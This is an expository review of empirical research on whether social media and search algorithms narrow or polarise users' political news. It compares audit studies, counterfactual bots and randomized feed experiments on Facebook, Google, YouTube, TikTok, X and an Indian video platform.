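Friends supply the posts, an algorithm ranks them, and people choose which to click. Friends narrowed what liberals saw by far the most, by about 21 percentage points. Facebook (2015) concluded that friends and clicks both mattered more than ranking. This is true for conservatives, for whom clicks removed 4 points and ranking removed 1. For liberals, ranking removed slightly more than clicks did, but Facebook's announcement obscured this by averaging the two groups.

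Subtracting one stage from the next does not fully separate the causes either. Suppose the ranking picks the like-minded stories Tom finds hardest to resist. He then clicks on fewer opposing stories, and this appears in the table as his choice. Roth suggests a comparison that the 2015 study did not make, between these results and the clicks people make when no algorithm has selected the stories.

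The same algorithm can also have opposite effects on different audiences. Hosanagar and Miller simulated users and items as points on a map, with one axis running from progressive to conservative. Users at first know only the items near their own position or near the centre. In each of 500 rounds, a recommender shows each user one more item, and the user picks from the items they know, usually choosing one close to their own position.

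The researchers compared two collaborative filters. One recommends the most popular item among the ten users most similar to the person receiving the recommendation. The other, meant to reduce popularity bias, picks at random from the items those ten have consumed, with popular items more likely to be picked. The researchers then linked every two users who had consumed the same item and measured the share of links that connected the two political groups.

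| Links between the two groups | Polarised groups | Overlapping groups |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular item | 43% | 44% |
| Random item, weighted by popularity | 13% | 47% |

If the groups were equal in size and politics made no difference, about half of the links would cross between them. Reducing popularity bias brought the overlapping groups slightly closer together but drove the polarised groups far apart, probably because popular items near the political centre had given the polarised groups something in common. An engineer who tested the change only on the overlapping groups would have missed this effect. The simulated users chose in the same way throughout, so the result reflects the data and mathematics and does not account for differences in how people respond.

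Roth sorts recommenders by whether they lead users to a wider or narrower range of content than users would have found alone. On the blogging site Tumblr, people who explored by themselves mostly subscribed to blogs close to the ones they already followed. Recommendations pointed users to well-connected blogs further away, and their subscriptions became more varied. Most of the studies Roth reviews, including several on films and music, also found that recommendations widened users' range, and Roth concludes that users themselves are one of the main sources of limitation. But people who accept recommendations may be more curious to begin with, and sending everyone to the same well-connected blogs could still make people more alike.

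### What Google showed and what people clicked

Researchers can ask volunteers to install a browser extension that records what a site shows them and what they open. This lets researchers distinguish what people are shown from how they respond in ordinary use, but they cannot tell what the site would have shown with a different algorithm.

Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, used such an extension during the American elections of 2018 and 2020. They saved 105,327 pages of search results from 276 people in 2018 and 227,659 pages from 459 people in 2020. The version published in *Nature* in 2023 used smaller samples of 275 and 418 people, according to Northeastern University.

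The researchers gave each news site a score from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. They then compared the average strong Republican with the average strong Democrat.

| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in their Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News they opened from those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| News in all their browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

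On this scale, the 2020 gap in search results is about as large as the gap between The Washington Post and The New York Times. Age and the wording of searches accounted for much of it. In both years, people's browsing differed more than their search results, which is the opposite of what a filter bubble on Google would produce.

People choose what to search for, although Google influences the wording by suggesting ways to complete their searches. Roth cites experiments in which these suggestions mostly saved typing and hardly changed where people ended up. Google's suggestions of related searches may have more influence, because they can steer people with unusual questions toward more common ones.

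Google also gave news sites a more politically mixed readership. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) placed participants on a political scale from 0 to 10 and calculated the variance among each site's visitors. The variance averaged 3.59 for visits through Google and 2.92 for other visits. Left-wing and right-wing readers were thus more likely to visit the same sites, which is one way people's news reading can be alike. Robertson and colleagues likewise cite audits in which Google returned much the same mainstream national outlets for a given set of searches.

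These records also predate Google's AI Overviews, and a log of clicks would miss whatever people learn from those.

### Test accounts on YouTube and TikTok

Researchers use automated test accounts, often called sock puppets, to see what a platform recommends. They decide exactly what each account watches, so if two accounts behave alike except for the politics of the videos they watch, differences in their recommendations must come from the platform's software or the videos available. But researchers can't learn from these accounts what real people see, or what those people would have watched without recommendations.

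Results depend heavily on how researchers set up the accounts. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* compared real users with automated browsers that had no viewing history. Real people who searched for anti-vaccine videos got more pro-vaccine recommendations, and fewer irrelevant ones, than the automated browsers did. Recommendations that started from a World Health Organization vaccine video rarely led to anti-vaccine material.

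TikTok suits such tests because its For You feed plays one recommended video after another and leaves users little to choose. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) completed 323 runs with test accounts over 27 weeks. Partisan accounts spent a day watching up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Neutral accounts skipped the first day. The accounts received more than 280,000 recommendations in total.

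Both kinds of partisan account got more videos from their own side than neutral accounts did, so TikTok's recommendations reflected the simulated preferences, but not equally. Republican accounts received about 11.5 per cent more material favouring their side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more from the opposing side, most of it attacks on their own party. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2 per cent of the partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8 per cent of those shown to Republican accounts.

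User choice cannot explain this asymmetry directly, because the accounts followed the same script. Ibrahim and colleagues found that likes, comments, views and follower counts explained only part of it. They could not determine whether the rest came from TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else. They classified only videos with English transcripts, about a quarter of all recommendations.

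Partisan accounts received increasingly one-sided recommendations as the election approached. This trend could not have come from a feedback loop in which accounts built up a history over the campaign, because the researchers created new accounts every week. But within a single week, political videos surged after the first day and then became less common, although they never fell to the level seen in neutral accounts.

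The direction of a skew can differ between platforms. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit with 360 test accounts in six ideological groups, found a leftward tilt.

### Bots that copy real viewers

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) compared recommendations with real viewing by having bots imitate actual people, based on their viewing histories. The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen recorded from October 2021 to December 2022. The main experiment used 125 of these histories, 93 from a group whose news was mostly far-right and 32 from a group whose news was almost entirely centrist.

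For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos in the same order, which gave YouTube the same information about each of them. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three ignored the person and followed recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, another took a random sidebar video, and the last took a random video from the homepage. The researchers calculated

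preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

A positive number means the person watched more partisan videos than YouTube's recommendations would have supplied. The number was positive on average under all three rules. It was small for centrists and larger for people who had watched more far-right videos. Each far-right video among the first 60 increased the number by 0.002 to 0.003, so 20 of them would add 0.04 to 0.06, which is substantial given that the standard deviation across videos is 0.08. The bots that followed recommendations did not drift toward more extreme videos.

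This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube pushes passive viewers toward extremism, but weaker evidence about people who choose actively. Suppose a sidebar lists 30 videos, six of them far-right. A bot that picks at random watches a far-right video one time in five, while a person who wants them can pick one every time. Under this method, the whole difference counts as the person's preference, even though the sidebar supplied every video and the person might have had trouble finding them without it.

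A second experiment came close to testing lock-in. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to a centrist's history. Far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar about 30 videos after the switch, regardless of the length of the earlier history. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after the longer far-right history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones. Past viewing therefore continues to have some effect on YouTube's recommendations, but new behaviour largely overrides it. However, the bots watched only the videos assigned to them. A person trying to give up far-right videos might click on one still on the homepage and be recommended more as a result.

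Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the years after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce what it calls borderline content. Their viewing histories don't include what people watched on phones, and their bots went through months of viewing in two or three days. They also scored whole channels rather than individual videos, and the same shortcut caused a dispute about Facebook.

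### The dispute over Facebook's ranking

González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, used data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election to compare the political news that could have appeared in users' feeds, the news that did appear, and the news users engaged with. Their segregation index is 0 if liberals and conservatives get their news from exactly the same places and 1 if they share no sources. They reported that segregation was already high in the available news, higher in what feeds showed after Facebook's ranking, and higher still in what users engaged with.

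Messing (2023), in *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, objected that the rise in segregation after ranking depended on grouping stories by website. Suppose 100 liberals see a YouTube video praising a new law, and 100 conservatives see another attacking it. Segregation is 0 if the videos are grouped by website, because everyone used the same source, but 1 if each page is counted separately. When the researchers measured segregation by page, it was much higher overall but about the same before and after ranking.

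Messing, who co-wrote Facebook's 2015 study while employed there, suggests an explanation in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023). Facebook may have ranked links to sites with mixed politics, such as YouTube and Reddit, low in the feed. Feeds with fewer of these links would look more segregated by website even if the stories were no more one-sided than before.

González-Bailón and Lazer reply that the stable average combines opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation in posts by users and Pages but greatly reduced it in posts from groups. Even when measured by page, the cluster of stories with an almost purely conservative audience grew after ranking. Messing considers the increases very small, while González-Bailón and Lazer call them substantial.

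Both sides accept that grouping by website understates segregation, so the figures by page deserve more weight. Those figures suggest that in 2020 Facebook's ranking had little net effect on how divided its users' political news was, because most of the division already existed in the posts available to each user. Facebook has since added more recommended posts from outside people's networks, so friends and followed Pages now limit the feed less.

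### Following, liking and replying on X

People make several kinds of choice on a platform, and these can conflict. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the survey of 715 X users, compares how users ranked 19 values with how strongly posts expressed them. It uses a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites.

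| | Correlation with users' stated values |
|---|---|
| Posts by accounts they follow | 0.30 |
| What the algorithm promotes from those posts | −0.15 |
| Democrats' likes | 0.25 |
| Republicans' likes | 0.22 |
| Democrats' replies | −0.07 |
| Republicans' replies | 0.06 |

People follow accounts that broadly share their values, but X's algorithm favours the posts from those accounts that fit their values less well. Both measurements cover only followed accounts, so posts from strangers in the For You feed cannot explain the mismatch. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the algorithm mostly reflects people's choices about whom to follow.

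X's ranking could still be responding to Democrats' replies. It has long given a predicted reply far more weight than a like, so if Democrats often reply to posts they object to, the system may learn to show them more such posts. Epstein and colleagues proposed this loop but did not test whether it causes the mismatch. The evidence about replies is also thin. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of recorded engagement. With 961 usable responses from 149 people, that would mean only about 65 replies.

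The mismatch was much larger for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04. In a repeat of the study, the Republican figure was slightly positive. The feeds date from September and October 2024, and X has since reduced the weight of replies relative to likes, so the pattern may have changed.

News coverage claimed more than these results support. Bonk (2026), in *Study Finds X Algorithm Prioritizes Ragebait That Disproportionately Impacts Democrats*, presented the study as evidence about deliberately provocative posts, but the researchers measured the values in posts, not how provocative they were. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes an algorithm that drifts further from what users care about as it learns. The study could not detect such a drift because it compared feeds at only one point and recorded engagement for the next 24 hours.

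Whether X's feed reflects people's choices therefore depends on which choices count. The feed departs from the accounts they chose to follow, but it may respond to their urge to argue. The audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues found a similar conflict. Users only slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement-based ranking selected, yet Twitter's own tests showed that this ranking made people spend more time on the site.

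### Choices that earlier recommendations have shaped

Studies that separate the effects of people's choices from those of algorithmic ranking usually treat a person's friends, subscriptions and habits as given, even though recommenders helped to form them. *Challenges in Understanding Human-Algorithm Entanglement During Online Information Consumption* argues that people and algorithms shape each other, and that today's interactions can change the social network that later feeds draw on.

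Facebook suggests friends, Pages and groups. If Tom accepts a suggestion to befriend Ana, every story she later shares counts as part of the network he chose. In the 2015 study, friends reduced opposing news for liberals by about 21 points, and ranking reduced it by 2. If friend suggestions had caused a third of the reduction from friends, Facebook's software would have caused 9 points of the reduction rather than 2. Messing acknowledges that the study's emphasis on individual choice ignored this possible influence. Nobody knows the fraction, and it could be small, since many suggested friends are people users already know.

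Following an account also affects users after they leave the feed where they found it. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) describes an experiment on X in which changes in political views persisted after people returned to a chronological feed, where accounts they had newly followed would still appear.

The same problem affects the bots that copied YouTube viewers. The real people had watched their videos on a site full of recommendations, perhaps after years of using it, so their histories don't show what they would have liked without YouTube's influence. The experiment can therefore show whether recommendations now pull a partisan viewer further in that direction, but not how the viewer became partisan. Finding that out would require randomly varying what new users see and following them for a long time.

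### Small groups behind the averages

An effect can be large for a few people yet barely change the average. Robertson and colleagues found that about 12 per cent of participants made 90 per cent of all visits to unreliable news in both 2018 and 2020. Exposure to unreliable news in Google's results was less concentrated, with 31 per cent of participants accounting for 90 per cent of it in 2018 and 25 per cent in 2020. This fits the user-choice explanation, since many more people were shown unreliable news than sought it out.

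On YouTube, just over 1 per cent of the sampled viewing histories belonged to the group that watched mostly far-right news. Hosseinmardi and colleagues deliberately included many of these histories so that they would not be lost in an average across all viewers. They found that recommendations were more moderate than what these viewers watched, so heavy exposure in a small group is not in itself evidence that an algorithm caused it. However, the heaviest far-right viewers contributed only 17 histories.

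Most studies do not oversample in this way. Suppose a recommender increased the share of extreme videos by 30 percentage points for 1 per cent of users and changed nothing for anyone else. The average would rise by 0.3 points, and a study of 459 volunteers would include about five affected people. Among YouTube's more than 250 million American users, over 2.5 million would be affected.

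## What happens when real users' feeds are changed

Researchers can use test accounts to see what a platform recommends, but not how those recommendations affect people. To measure that, they have to change the feeds of randomly chosen users and leave other users' feeds alone. The two groups start out alike on average, so any later difference too large to be chance must come from the change to the feed.

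These experiments measure what people see, what they do on the platform and what they think. An effect on one does not guarantee an effect on the next. Researchers often report attitude changes in standard deviations so that results from different survey scales can be compared. If attitudes follow a bell curve, an increase of 0.1 standard deviations moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

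### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Academics and Meta employees jointly ran several experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. In one, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting users from the default algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months.

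The chronological feed changed what these people saw a great deal. On both platforms, it contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, it also contained fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Messing points to a result in the paper's supplement showing that Facebook's ranking gave people less political content from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did, which conflicts with the idea of a filter bubble.

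People with the chronological feed also spent much less time on the platforms and were less active there. But Guess and colleagues found that the feed had no detectable effect on affective polarisation, polarisation over issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept Facebook's algorithm but made it demote all content from friends, Pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. The experiment included 23,377 people and ran over the same three months.

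| Share of posts seen | Usual feed | Like-minded sources demoted |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From sources on neither side | 25.6% | 35.9% |

The variety in the mix, measured by entropy, rose from the equivalent of 2.7 equally common groups to almost 3, the maximum. People's behaviour partly counteracted this. They engaged less with like-minded sources overall because they saw fewer posts from them, but they became more likely to react to each one they did see. They also became less likely to click or comment on each post from the other side.

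None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed significantly, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. They also tested subgroups, such as people with extreme views or little political knowledge, and none of the 272 results was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

One possible reason is that politics made up only 6.9 per cent of the typical user's Facebook feed. Someone who sees 267 posts a day, the average in the group with the usual feed, would see about 18 political ones. If these came from the same mix of sources as everything else, the experiment would have removed three or four like-minded political posts a day. The feed also stayed about as hostile as before, with uncivil posts falling only from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent.

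For ethical reasons, the researchers reduced like-minded content but did not test increasing it. They acknowledge that an increase might polarise people more than a reduction depolarises them. Most participants had also used Facebook for years, and a three-month experiment cannot undo or measure the effects of that use.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

While these experiments were running, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes altered the algorithmic feed that Guess and colleagues compared with the chronological one. Readers might therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

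Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent between 3 November 2020 and early March 2021. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological share is set at 100, the algorithmic share is about 59. If the emergency changes had lowered the algorithmic share by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them (59 / 0.76). The ordinary algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but the gap would have been about half as large.

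This correction is rough. It is too large because nearly six weeks of the experiment came before 3 November. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge of election misinformation could have exaggerated the fall they measured.

Guess and colleagues had already written in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues consider this caveat insufficient because the comparison feed changed during the study. *Science*, which had published the paper, responded to the criticism with an editorial by Thorp and Vinson (2024), *Context matters in social media*. According to the Wall Street Journal report in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editors wanted a more prominent caveat than a critical letter usually provides.

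The argument has since widened to Meta's role in the research. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a response to two of the collaboration's academics, objects that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. It also argues that results that rely on a platform's own classifiers are hard to replicate. Nyhan and colleagues state that the lead academics had the final say on the analysis and that Meta could not block publication. These terms protect against suppressed results, but they don't prevent a company from changing its product halfway through a study.

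The criticism weakens the finding about untrustworthy content more than the findings about attitudes. It also matters less for Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, since the same underlying algorithm ranked both groups' feeds. Still, both experiments took place while Meta was trying to calm Facebook, and a less restrained algorithm might have had more influence.

Nobody can repeat the experiments. Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021, under pressure from TikTok, so the results published in 2023 described a product that no longer existed.

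### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues started with people who were already using the algorithmic feed, so they could only test the effect of switching it off. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of switching it on as well as off. Working without X's involvement, they recruited active American users of the platform through the polling company YouGov. They paid these users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023.

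Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 76 per cent had been using the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. Random assignment therefore switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others, while the rest kept the feed they had. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

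| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All five effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. The measure of Republican priorities, which covers issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, rose from 37.8 to 42.5 per cent. Each person's score moves in steps of a third, so the average rise is equivalent to about one person in seven moving up one step.

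Across all the questions about policy and current events combined, switching the algorithm on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved opinion by 0.02, which was indistinguishable from zero. The comparison for switching off included 3,759 people, versus 1,206 for switching on, so an equally large shift in the opposite direction would almost certainly have shown up.

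Users who were switched to the algorithm came to care more about conservative issues, but neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with.

The positive results come from a fairly small group. Only 580 people switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed. For those who started on the chronological feed, the results on followed accounts come from 556 people who shared their account names. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Republican priorities runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points, so the true effect could be slight or almost twice the estimate. The changes seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably.

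In the final survey, 85 per cent of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Some had installed a browser extension that let the researchers see the setting directly, and 89 per cent of them were on the right feed. Use of the wrong feed would tend to make the measured effects smaller. Just over a fifth of participants dropped out between the surveys, but the rate was almost the same for both assigned feeds, and further checks suggested that dropout did not produce the results.

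### What X's algorithm showed people

The extension also saved the first 100 posts each person would see under both settings. A language model then classified the posts by political leaning and type of account.

| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Posts by political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
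| Posts by news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts by entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |

The largest political change was in who supplied the posts. Activists' share rose, while news outlets' share fell by more than half. The algorithmic feed showed relatively more conservative posts than the chronological feed, but liberal posts were still about twice as common as conservative ones in both, which is not surprising in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

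The algorithm made the political mix in Democrats' feeds less one-sided, raising the conservative share of political posts from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent. For Republicans and independents, that share rose from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent. Both groups' feeds shifted toward conservative posts, whereas a filter bubble would have moved them in opposite directions.

The tilt does not necessarily reflect the owner's politics. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes whatever is engaging, and that the engaging content in this setting happened to be more conservative.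 The same mechanism could favour the left on another platform or in another country.

### How new follows create lock-in

Switching off an algorithm does not undo the choices people made while using it. Suppose Tom uses the chronological feed on X and follows 100 accounts that each post once a day. He switches to the algorithmic feed and follows five political activists it suggests, who each post ten times a day. When he switches back, a third of the 150 daily posts in his chronological feed come from accounts the algorithm suggested.

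Gauthier and colleagues found signs of this in the chronological feeds of people who had started the study on that setting. Posts by conservative accounts made up a larger share of the chronological feed for those who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than for those who had never switched. The difference was 9 percentage points, a relative increase of 60 per cent. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment. The size of the later difference is uncertain because it was measured only in the few hundred people who ran the extension at the end.

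This could explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect. People who had used it for years had probably already followed the accounts that influenced them, and those accounts stayed in their feeds. Gauthier and colleagues also cite an experiment in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. That result is consistent with this explanation, because people who leave a platform also stop seeing the accounts they followed there.

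This experiment comes closest of these to testing lock-in by giving similar users different pasts. But the researchers did not follow anyone from their first use of the algorithm through to switching it off, so the design cannot support Nature Asia's summary that changed views persisted after people returned to a chronological feed. A longer study could switch the algorithm off again after seven weeks and check whether the new follows and opinions last. Tom can also unfollow the activists at any time, so he is locked in only to the extent that he is reluctant to do so.

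The asymmetry may also reflect differences between the people who used each feed. Users had to deliberately choose the chronological feed, and those who had done so were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results. But people who choose their own settings might also differ in ways the survey did not measure, such as having a stronger desire for control, and might react differently to the same posts.

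### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a website that looked like YouTube and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments. In the first three, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, the site offered four recommendations taken from YouTube's own. For one group, three of the four matched the political side of the video they had just watched, while the other group got two from each side.

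The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Averaged over the three experiments, liberals with slanted recommendations chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals with balanced ones. Among conservatives, slanted recommendations lowered the share of liberal videos by 12 points. People also added to the imbalance by choosing videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than they would have at random.

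Attitudes hardly changed. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, the experiments could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04, and most results were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative on the minimum wage, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. This experiment had the largest sample, so these may be small real effects that the others missed, but they did not appear in the second experiment, which also covered the minimum wage.

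The opening video sometimes had a larger effect on moderates than the recommendations did. This makes it harder to argue that people's views on these issues were too fixed to show a measurable change. It also suggests that what someone watches matters more than a moderate tilt in the recommendations that follow.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea that YouTube leads people to increasingly extreme videos. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increasing extremity had no detectable effect, although moderates responded to whether the sequence was liberal or conservative.

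The average session lasted 23 minutes, which is long for a laboratory study of persuasion but cannot reproduce months of recommendations. The site also did not tailor its suggestions to anyone's viewing history. The results are evidence against rapid mass radicalisation, but they provide little evidence about slow change or about a small group of susceptible people.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

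*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), which Piccardi and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025, changed the tone of people's feeds rather than their political balance. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party, and the extension moved them up for some participants and down for others.

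The survey used a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made people feel about two points warmer toward the other party, and seeing more made them about two points colder. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. The researchers compare this shift with about three years of change in affective polarisation in the United States, but the experiment does not show whether it lasted.

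The experiment also shows why a platform might not make this change voluntarily. People with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. The experiment did not need X's agreement because the extension worked in participants' own browsers. Such experiments have been rare. As the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) explains, testing a platform's features on real users generally requires the company's help, which it rarely gives.

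### Random posts on an Indian platform

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment on an Indian platform that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. From February to the end of 2023, the platform showed 2 million users randomly drawn posts instead of personalised ones and kept 6 million others on the normal algorithm for comparison. Users had accepted such tests in the terms of service but did not know they were taking part, so the results do not depend on who volunteers for research.

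Kalra analysed 231,814 active users of the Hindi version and focused on toxic posts, many of which attacked India's Muslim minority. Google's Perspective software rated each post's toxicity from 0 to 1, and Kalra counted anything above 0.2 as toxic, a low threshold meant to catch most toxic posts. In the first month, people with random feeds saw 27 per cent fewer toxic posts, about 14 instead of 19. They also spent 35 per cent less time on the platform, so the change would be expensive for the company.

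The average combines opposite changes. The number of toxic posts seen fell from 38 to about 19 among the fifth of users whose earlier feeds had been most toxic, and rose from 10 to 13 among the fifth whose feeds had been least toxic. The gap between the two groups shrank from 28 posts to about 6. Random selection reduced one kind of narrowing by giving each person a more varied feed, but it increased homogenisation by making different people's feeds more alike.

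The number of toxic posts people shared fell by 20 per cent, while the number they saw fell by 27 per cent. Kalra reports that the chance of sharing a toxic post after seeing it rose by 18 per cent. The totals imply a rise of about 10 per cent (0.80 / 0.73 = 1.10), so the 18 per cent figure is probably an average of individual users' rates.

Kalra concludes that people seek out what they already like. Users did search more, but posts found this way were only 0.01 per cent of those viewed. A simpler explanation is that people want to share a certain number of posts they like and become less selective when they see fewer of them. Nyhan and colleagues found the same pattern on Facebook, where people reacted more readily to like-minded posts once these became scarcer.

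A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes, and it could have detected differences as small as five percentage points. Users whose feeds had been the most toxic also reported spending more time on other apps, where they may have seen similar material.

### Why the results differ

The experiments on X and Facebook agree more than their headline findings suggest. Guess and colleagues, studying Facebook, and Gauthier and colleagues, studying X, both found no change in attitudes when they switched the algorithm off. Only Gauthier and colleagues also tested switching it on, which did change attitudes. Facebook's algorithm may therefore have affected users in ways the Meta studies could not detect, but the result from X does not prove that it did, and nobody has published an equivalent test of switching it on at Facebook.

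The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. About half of the posts in the X users' feeds were political, compared with 7 per cent for the typical Facebook user. The researchers defined political content differently, but that is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. An algorithm that tilts political content can therefore affect a much larger share of the feed on X.

The effect also depends on what the researchers changed. Nyhan and colleagues altered whom people heard from, while Piccardi and colleagues altered how hostile the posts were. If feeling-thermometer ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the two-point shift on X equals 0.1 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues had a large enough sample to detect an effect of that size but did not find one, most likely because their change left most of the hostility in place. An expert quoted by Science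 Media Centre Spain similarly concludes that reducing animosity has a measurable effect, whereas adjusting ideological exposure often does little.

This would also help explain a puzzle described in *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test* (Ludwig, Müller and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments on ideological news recommendation in Germany and the United States. Research has challenged the assumption that recommenders mostly surround people with uniform opinions, yet some studies suggest that using algorithmic platforms increases polarisation. If hostile posts cause the polarisation, a feed could polarise people while showing them plenty of opposing views.

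Facebook's chronological feed contained fewer uncivil posts but did not reduce affective polarisation, which complicates the explanation. However, the feed also contained more political and untrustworthy content, which may have cancelled out the benefit of less incivility.

Some attitudes are easier to change than others. On X, users' opinions about current events changed but their party identification did not, and Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about the parties are too rigid to shift in a few weeks. Piccardi and colleagues shifted such feelings in ten days, so rigidity cannot fully explain the result. A feed may have to target these feelings directly to change them.

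The ten-day experiment changed attitudes, whereas the three-month experiments on Facebook did not, so duration alone does not explain the difference. But all of these experiments are short compared with the years that many people have spent on these platforms. They could all miss an effect that builds up over five years, or one that happened mostly in someone's first month on a platform.

### Effects on a whole network

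Even a perfect experiment on individual users can fail to measure an algorithm's effect on society, because users whose feeds are changed still hear from people whose feeds are not. If everyone's feed became calmer, a user's friends would become calmer too, and this would affect the user in turn.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a calmer feed directly reduces a person's hostility by *a* points, and each one-point fall in the average hostility of their friends reduces it by a further *b* points. If researchers change only a few people's feeds, the friends stay the same and the measured effect is *a*. If the platform changes everyone's feed, the total effect *x* has to satisfy

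*x* = *a* + *bx*

which gives

*x* = *a* / (1 − *b*)

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the effect on the whole network is 2 points, twice the experimental estimate. With *b* = 0.8, it is 5 points. If people instead react against their friends, *b* is negative and the experiment overstates the effect. None of these trials measured *b*, so nobody knows how much their results understate or overstate the effect of changing a whole platform.

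The Indian experiment had little of this interference, because most people on that platform do not follow one another and only 1 per cent of users received random posts. It therefore measures individual behaviour well, but with so few users receiving random posts, it cannot show what would happen if everyone received them and the makers of toxic videos lost much of their audience. Liu and colleagues also kept the supply of videos fixed.

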